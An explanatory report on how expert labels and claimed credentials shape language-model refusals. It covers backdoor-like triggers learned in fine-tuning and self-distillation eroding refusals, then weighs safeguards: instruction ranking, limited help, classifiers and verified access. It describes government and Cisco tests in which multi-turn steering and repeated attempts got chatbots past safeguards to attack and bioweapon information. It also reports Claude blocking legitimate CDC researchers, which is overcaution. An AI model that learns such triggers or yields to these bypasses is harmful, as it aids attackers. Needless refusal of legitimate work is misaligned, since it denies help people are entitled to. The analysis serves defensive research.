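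The researchers use a simple regression model to explain the pattern. It predicts the share of a trait that the model will show when the trigger appears in an ordinary conversation:

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}.$$

Here n_p is the number of examples with both the trigger and the trait, and n_c is the number of clean examples. q measures how closely the clean tasks match those in the triggered examples, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. The trigger is a small feature of the prompt, so c is much larger than a.

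With a set to 50 and c to 1,500, the researchers' illustrative values, 5,000 triggered examples and no clean ones give 3%. Adding 1,000 closely matched clean examples raises this to 37%, and adding 10,000 raises it to 69%. Adding any amount of unrelated clean data (q = 0) leaves it at 3%.

The formula predicts that triggered examples alone can never produce much of an effect, but Gemma 3 4B learned the German backdoor from about 50,000 of them without any clean data. GPT-4.1 also became sensitive to educational wording without clean examples in its training set. Contrast between clean and triggered examples makes a trigger more likely, but training without it can still produce one.

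### When one copy of a model sees the solution

Some training methods do give a model expert-level solutions. In on-policy self-distillation, one copy of a model acts as a teacher and another as a student. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) describes the original version of the method, as used for mathematics. The student receives a problem and writes an answer. The teacher receives the problem, a reference solution and the student's answer, and gives a probability for every possible next token at each point in that answer. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

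For problem x, reference solution y\* and the first n − 1 tokens of the student's answer ŷ, the gap at position n is

$$D_n = \sum_v p_T(v \mid x, y^*, \hat{y}_{<n})\,\log\frac{p_T(v \mid x, y^*, \hat{y}_{<n})}{p_S(v \mid x, \hat{y}_{<n})}.$$

The sum covers every token v in the vocabulary, and p_T and p_S are the teacher's and student's probabilities. Training reduces the average gap over the whole answer. The original method updates only the student's weights.

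The two copies start out identical, and the teacher's only advantage is the solution, which can be enough to improve the student. The best checkpoint of Qwen3 1.7B scored 43.9% on a 2025 mathematics competition, but the score had fallen to 41.1% by the end of training. Robert and Qader also cite losses of up to 17% when the method is used on models that reason before answering, and they warn that students may come to rely on information they won't have later.

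The method could affect refusals if seeing a solution changes how readily the teacher helps. Suppose the student is equally likely to open with help or a refusal, while the teacher, having seen the solution, opens with help 80% of the time. The gap at that position is 0.8 × ln 1.6 + 0.2 × ln 0.4, or about 0.19. Training reduces this gap by making the student more likely to open with help, so the student would refuse less often even without being shown a solution.

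An expert label would have the same kind of effect if it appeared only in the teacher's prompt. The student never sees the label, so it could not learn from this training to comply only when the label is present. Any effect of the label on the teacher would become part of the student's general behaviour, and a tester who looked only for a trigger would miss it.

This is a prediction about requests that the teacher might refuse. Robert and Qader review mathematical reasoning, where models have little reason to refuse, so the accuracy results don't show what happens to refusals. A test would need to give the student the same harmful requests before and after training. It would also need a comparison model whose teacher received irrelevant text instead of the solution, to separate the effect of the solution from the effect of the training procedure.

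### Which data would turn an expert label into a trigger

These experiments suggest that the effect of an expert label depends on what else is in the training set. The label should become a trigger for compliance when it predicts whether the assistant helps, especially if the training set also shows the assistant refusing the same kinds of request without the label. The table applies this to five possible datasets. Its predictions are inferences, since the experiments used other phrases and mostly measured other behaviour.

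| Fine-tuning data | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Labelled sensitive requests answered, similar unlabelled ones refused | Strong trigger, with refusals mostly intact when the label is absent |
| Labelled harmful requests answered, nothing else in the data | General loss of refusals, with little added by the label |
| Harmless problems with labelled solutions only | Some general loss, and possibly a weak trigger |
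| Harmless problems, half with the label, all answered | Some general loss, but no trigger for compliance |
| Sensitive requests with and without the label, refused equally often | No trigger |

The dataset in the first row could arise by accident. A company might collect security questions that specialists had answered in full, label those answers expert-level, and add similar questions that an ordinary assistant had declined. A reviewer might find each part reasonable, but together they would teach the model to answer such questions when the label is present and refuse them when it is absent.

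The prediction for harmful data without contrasting examples is based on another experiment by Clarke and colleagues. Fine-tuning on risky financial advice made their model misaligned on every kind of prompt. Adding a trigger to the bad advice and mixing in general instructions confined the misbehaviour to prompts with the trigger. When every example contains the phrase, training does little to link the behaviour to it.

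Fine-tuning on labelled solutions to harmless problems is the most likely case in practice and the hardest to predict. Under the regression model, the label should barely act as a trigger. But in earlier work on prompt templates, models lost more safety when the test format resembled that of their harmless training data. A label that appears in every example is part of that format, so it would not be surprising if models complied somewhat more with harmful requests when the label is present.

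Developers might try to protect the model by adding a few hundred harmful requests with refusals to such a dataset, and leave the expert label off them because nobody wrote a solution. The label would then appear only where the assistant helps, so training could tie refusals to either the missing label or the harmfulness of the request. The label might still gain little influence, because earlier safety training already taught the model to detect harmful requests. Putting the label on some of the refusals would remove the ambiguity.

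*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tested that remedy directly. The researchers replaced 5%, 25% or 50% of the responses under an inoculation prompt with ones that showed good behaviour instead of the unwanted trait, keeping the user's requests and the total amount of training the same. The prompt became a weaker trigger in every set-up they tested. For an expert label, the equivalent would be to include training examples in which the label is present and the assistant refuses a harmful request.

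Fine-tuning on harmless data in which half the answers carry the label could still have a side effect. If the labelled answers are longer or more precise than the others, the model may learn to give more detail when it sees the label. The label may then leave the refusal rate for dangerous requests unchanged but make the instructions more useful when the model complies. Scoring refusals and harmful detail separately would reveal this.

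### Separating a trigger from a general loss of refusals

The test of labelled training compares a model fine-tuned on labelled solutions with one fine-tuned on the same solutions without the label. The trigger effect is the change that the label makes to the first model's compliance rate, minus the change it makes to the second's. Adding the original model to the test also measures the general loss of refusals. If C is the compliance rate, with the first subscript for training (U for the original model, 0 for no label) and the second for the test prompt, that loss is

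$$\text{general loss} = C_{00} - C_{U0}.$$

The next table gives invented results for two possible outcomes.

| Model | Test without the label | Test with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5% | 6% |
| Fine-tuned without the label | 20% | 22% |
| Fine-tuned with the label, if there is only a general loss | 20% | 22% |
| Fine-tuned with the label, if it becomes a trigger | 7% | 45% |

In both cases, training on the solutions without the label lowers the refusal rate by 15 points. If the label has no special role, the trigger effect is zero. If the label becomes a trigger, the effect is (45 − 7) − (22 − 20), or 36 points. An ordinary safety test would then be misleading, because the model with the trigger complies with only 7% of unlabelled requests and looks safer than the model trained without the label, which complies with 20%.

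The comparison needs a model fine-tuned on the same solutions without the label, because fine-tuning on solutions might make a model more responsive to any mention of expertise, even if no label appeared in training. Comparing the labelled model only with the original can't separate that effect from the label's. In the trigger case, using only the original would give (45 − 7) − (6 − 5), or 37 points, which is nearly right.

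The test prompts should include a paraphrase of the expert label and a statement that no expert wrote the solutions, in addition to the usual controls (a beginner label and a neutral sentence). The two additions would help show whether the model is responding to the label's meaning or its wording.

Each version also needs several training runs. Results for the Hitler persona ranged from 0% to 90% between models that differed only in random seed, so one labelled model and one unlabelled model could differ greatly by chance. Sampling more answers from the same two models would not fix this. The tester should treat each training run as a separate observation and report how much the trigger effect varies between runs.

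## Safeguards that do not rely on unverified claims

Every framing discussed so far reaches the model as text, which anyone can write. A poisoner can claim to be a toxicologist in the same words a real toxicologist would use, and an attacker can easily add the words "expert-level" to a document. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, explains misuse by saying that generative AI "cannot easily distinguish harmless requests from malicious instructions or use".

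Developers can train the model to give unverified claims less weight, limit what any answer contains, have a second program check the conversation, or verify the user's identity through a channel that an attacker can't write to. Only the identity check gives the provider new information about the user.

### Ranking instructions by where they come from

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions by their source in its October 2025 version. Root rules come only from the document itself, and nobody can override them. Below them are OpenAI's system messages, then instructions from the developer who built the application, then the user's instructions, then default guidelines that context can override. The assistant's own earlier messages, tool outputs and quoted text have no authority.

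The application attaches the role to each message, so a user who types "system message" is still sending a user message. But the model receives all the messages as one stream of tokens. It learns to give some roles priority over others only through training, and it can fail to do so.

Under this ranking, an instruction to answer everything should have no effect when it appears inside a pasted solution, because the solution is quoted text. Forged precedents should also have little effect. OpenAI lets developers submit assistant messages that the model never wrote, but it tells the model not to let its previous messages influence how it interprets higher-ranking principles.

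The claim "I am a toxicologist" is harder to handle because it isn't an instruction, so it creates no conflict for the ranking to settle. The claim makes no difference if a root rule forbids the answer for everyone, but when the right answer depends on who is asking, the model still has to decide how much weight to give it.

OpenAI has updated the document since then, including on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organizes the company's guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with an older one and judged the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection explains how conversations, memories and other contextual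 evidence should inform the model's understanding of what people intend. This revision bears on expertise because a stated profession is contextual evidence. A single false claim stored in the model's memory could affect many later conversations.

The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 relies more on judgment. It explains why Claude should act in certain ways and keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. A false credential doesn't change how a firm rule applies. In other cases, the model can weigh the credential against the rest of the conversation, which helps honest professionals but also gives a convincing liar a chance to mislead it.

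Ranking instructions by authority can get in the way of ordinary use. Someone who pastes in a colleague's checklist may want the model to carry it out, but the model should ignore instructions in quoted text unless a higher-ranking message gives them authority. The models' behavior also differs from the written rules. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) cites OpenAI's statement, released alongside the new version, that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". The October 2025 version contained the same admission.

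### Limited help

A model can give a partial answer instead of a full one or a refusal. OpenAI's October 2025 rules provide for "safe completion" in some categories, an answer that helps as far as it safely can. If asked about a dangerous chemical reaction, the model might explain why the reaction is dangerous and how to store the materials, but not give a procedure.

This makes a false credential less valuable, because the model can give the same limited answer to everyone. Suppose a full answer is worth 1 to a legitimate asker and does 30 units of harm in malicious hands, while a limited answer keeps 60% of the benefit and 10% of the harm. If 5% of askers are malicious, the expected values are

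$$\text{full} = 0.95 \times 1 - 0.05 \times 30 = -0.55, \qquad \text{limited} = 0.95 \times 0.6 - 0.05 \times 3 = 0.42.$$

A refusal scores zero, so limited help is the best choice. But if the model accepts a credential and lowers its estimate of the share of askers who are malicious to 1.3%, the full answer scores 0.60 and limited help 0.55, so the model gives out the procedure. Limited help protects against false claims only if the model applies the same limit whatever the user claims.

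The kind of limit also matters. In the dual-use tests by Uppaal and colleagues, vague answers were no safer than direct ones. Switching to a safer task improved safety, but it would be of little use to a real expert who needed the original task done.

Someone can also combine limited answers into something harmful, even if each answer may be harmless alone. To detect this, the model would have to consider the whole conversation, or several conversations.

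### Separate classifiers

A classifier is a separate program, often a smaller language model, that reads the request, the answer or both and estimates whether they are harmful. The provider can then block the exchange even if the main model has complied with the request. OpenAI describes safety monitors of this kind that write out their reasoning, and it gave the UK AI Security Institute access to that reasoning when the institute tested safeguards against biological misuse. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic gave US and UK government researchers access to its classifier system.

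OpenAI also let the institute switch off individual safeguards during testing. With that kind of access, a tester studying expert claims could find out whether a claim got past the input filter, changed the model's answer, or did both.

An input classifier processes the credential along with the request, so the credential may also affect its decision. An output classifier can judge the answer without seeing what the user claimed, and a working procedure for something dangerous is the same whoever asked for it. But withholding the claim also removes context that might justify the answer. The classifier would treat an answer about lethal doses the same way whether it was written for a hospital pharmacist or anyone else.

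Classifiers vary widely in how much they help. Anthropic's prompt screening nearly stopped one attack that used long runs of examples, while Llama Guard 3 missed most of the persuasive jailbreaks that Zhao and colleagues gave it.

Even an accurate classifier mostly blocks innocent people if attacks are rare. If 1,000 out of a million conversations are attempts to get dangerous help, a classifier that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest will block 950 attempts and 4,995 legitimate conversations. This means 84% of its blocks will be mistakes. These mistakes will mostly affect people whose work sounds dangerous, such as virologists and the student network defenders whose legitimate requests models often refused.

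### The government's covert tests

In spring 2026, GAO investigators posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to test whether these layers could stop someone planning an attack. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026, reports that the prompts triggered safeguards on all four platforms, including refusals, removal of information and account suspensions. The investigators got around them with what GAO calls common safeguard-bypassing techniques, and each platform then produced feasible attack information in less than 12 hours.

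Two platforms gave information about an attack with explosives and two about attacks on the electrical grid. The investigators checked it through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. None of the information was new, but the platforms combined it into a workable plan within hours instead of weeks or months. Limited answers do not solve this assembly problem.

The published summary doesn't report whether the investigators claimed a profession, and it doesn't compare the same request with and without such a claim, so the tests can't show that expert framing made the safeguards easier to bypass. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that investigators randomly assigned each platform to one of the two scenarios and ran the experiment once per platform. One success in one attempt shows that an attack is possible, but it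 is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 2.5% to 100%. GAO redacted the details that would identify what each platform did, and the four companies told GAO that they had since improved their safeguards.

The tests do show that a model can fail to follow its developer's rules. ChatGPT was one of the four platforms that gave feasible information, even though OpenAI's October 2025 rules already barred its models from ever facilitating terrorism or other serious violence.

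Safeguards that fail sometimes will eventually fail against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, and each failure gets the account suspended with probability b, the chance of succeeding before suspension is

$$\frac{s}{s + (1-s)\,b}.$$

If each attempt has a 5% chance of getting past the model's refusals and accounts are never suspended, a user who keeps trying will eventually succeed. If each failed attempt also carries a 20% chance of suspension, the chance of succeeding with one account falls to 21%. Using five accounts in turn raises it to 69%. These figures overstate the protection because they treat attempts as independent, whereas a real attacker learns from each refusal. Still, suspensions work much better when a person can't register again, which requires some identity check.

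### Cisco's tests and the researchers who got blocked

The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, which relays reporting by the Wall Street Journal, describes a different failure, in which users got past safeguards by steering the conversation gradually. Researchers at Cisco, the networking company, used this method to draw out information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns.

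The article also gives attack success rates of 8% to 88% across 15 models, which its headline ties to bioweapon queries. These rates probably come from a broader study, Cisco's May report *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), which compared single-message attacks with attacks that adapted over several turns. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* gives the same lowest and highest rates for the study's adaptive attacks, about 8% for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite and 88% for a version of Grok 4.1 Fast.

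Adaptive attacks usually succeeded more often than single-message attacks. The success rate rose from about 18% to 73% for Gemini 3 Pro and from low single digits to between 11% and 16% for Claude models, but it fell for all three Amazon models. A safeguard that passes a single-message test may therefore do badly in conversation, so anyone testing an expert claim should let the conversation continue after the first refusal.

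The same article reports that Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were working with information about a pathogen during a virus outbreak. This incident was separate from Cisco's tests. It is a single case and doesn't show how often such requests are blocked, but few institutions seem to have a stronger claim to an answer.

A provider that knows which accounts belong to a disease-control agency can treat them differently, so the model doesn't have to work out who is typing. The Next Web concludes that the conflict between helping scientists and refusing others is structural and can't be solved, because a model that helps scientists helps everyone else too. That is true as long as everyone gets the same model with the same safeguards.

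### Checking identity outside the conversation

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) relaxes Claude's cybersecurity safeguards for professionals who apply and pass checks. Its October 2026 terms set up three tiers.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Authorized penetration testing, exploit development | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
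| Who can apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organizations also give their legal name, address and registration number. For the higher tiers, Anthropic asks for evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry or a certification directory. It warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government.

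Every tier prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with stated malicious intent, even for approved users. Anthropic also tells these users to expect some refusals and classifier blocks on permitted work while it refines its safeguards.

OpenAI runs a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that it began in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added tiers for people who further authenticate themselves as defenders. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, individual members must pass a government ID check and, since 1 September 2026, sign in with a hardware-backed passkey. Members who don't can still use ChatGPT with standard model access. OpenAI says on its application form for organizations that it doesn't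 expect these measures to prevent all misuse.

Approval under Anthropic's cybersecurity programme leaves its safeguards for research biology in place at every tier, so it would not have helped the blocked disease researchers. Relaxing biology safeguards is also a harder decision. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that Anthropic blocked scientists who had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". If the company's description of those users is accurate, they had real expertise, and an identity check would have confirmed it.

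### What an identity check is worth, and what it costs

The earlier calculation with Bayes' rule shows why a checked credential is better evidence than a typed one. Suppose again that 5% of askers are malicious and that 40% of legitimate askers present a credential. The credential's value as evidence then depends on how many malicious askers can present it too. The last column shows how large the potential harm can be, relative to the benefit, before helping stops being worthwhile. All figures are invented.

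| What the provider sees | Malicious askers who can present it | Chance that the asker is malicious | Largest acceptable ratio of harm to benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information about credentials | n/a | 5% | 19 |
| Typed claim, widely abused | 80% | 9.5% | 9.5 |
| Checked identity | 2% | 0.26% | 380 |
| Checked identity, after many account thefts | 10% | 1.3% | 76 |
| No checked identity, where 2% of malicious askers have one | n/a | 7.9% | 12 |

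With a reliable check, the provider can allow requests up to 20 times as risky as before. Requests beyond that limit should stay blocked for everyone, as with the prohibitions that apply in every tier.

Theft removes most of the gain in this example, so the rules on logging in matter as much as the ID check. A passkey proves that the user holds a particular device. Its secret never leaves that device, so a fake login page can't capture it. Anthropic requires organizations with Defense Access to use multi-factor authentication and to replace their API keys (the passwords that programs use) every seven days. From 15 December 2026, it will require phishing-resistant authentication and stop accepting long-lived keys. These measures don't stop a verified employee from passing answers on. For Red Team Access, Anthropic also requires background checks, company-controlled devices and controls on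 outbound network traffic.

The bottom row of the table shows that once many professionals have verified themselves, unverified askers look slightly more suspicious as a group, even though they include 60% of legitimate askers. A provider that based its policy on these figures would become stricter with all unverified askers, including those who did nothing wrong.

Some groups will be more likely to be left out than others. Anthropic's programme excludes users on the free plan, and individuals can't get past the lowest tier, however skilled they are. A small testing firm without a recognized accreditation or similar proof needs a registration at least a year old, two certified testers, public information about its services and a recent document from its client work. Members of a student defence team could apply for Defense Access individually or through their university, but they would have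 to do so before the competition, and people responding to a disease outbreak would have even less notice.

Users also give up some privacy. They hand over identity documents, and Anthropic requires data retention so that it can monitor for misuse, except for some organizations that already have an exemption. Security teams handle passwords, network maps and evidence of break-ins, so the people who most need access may be the least free to let another company keep their conversations. But without stored conversations, the provider would find it much harder to notice a stolen account.

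### If the model learned the label in fine-tuning

Instruction ranking and limited help both depend on the model's weights, which fine-tuning changes. A model that learned to comply when it sees an expert label might do so even when the label appears in quoted text that has no authority, and without treating the label as true. Safeguards outside the model still work after fine-tuning, but only while whoever controls the computer wants them to.

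| Safeguard | Fine-tuned model on the provider's servers | Downloaded weights on the user's own computer |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction ranking | May weaken | May weaken |
| Limited help | May weaken | May weaken |
| Deleting the label from prompts | Stops the exact wording, perhaps not paraphrases | User can switch it off |
| Output classifier | Still works | User can switch it off |
| Verified access | Still limits who can use the model | No effect |

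Deleting the label is the weakest of the external safeguards. In some fine-tuned models, prompts related to a trigger phrase, even ones that negated it, brought back hidden behaviour, so a filter would need to anticipate wording its designers never saw. Removing the source direction would need new tests, because a direction measured before fine-tuning may not control the new behaviour.

An output classifier can catch a harmful answer even if nobody knows that the model has a trigger. Fine-tuning the model doesn't change the classifier's separate weights, and the classifier evaluates the answer regardless of what led the model to write it. This holds only if the provider runs the classifier on customers' fine-tuned models without relaxing it. If the provider has relaxed it for a verified customer, harmful answers produced by a trigger in that customer's model are more likely to get through,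 and everyone with access to the model can set off the trigger.

Verified access can still control who trains a model and who uses it, but it can't detect whether a customer's training data has taught the model to treat the label "expert-level" as permission to answer harmful requests. Even a customer with a verified identity might not know this had happened. To find out, the provider or the customer would have to test the fine-tuned model on the same harmful requests with and without the label, with the classifier switched off, before anyone relaxed a safeguard.
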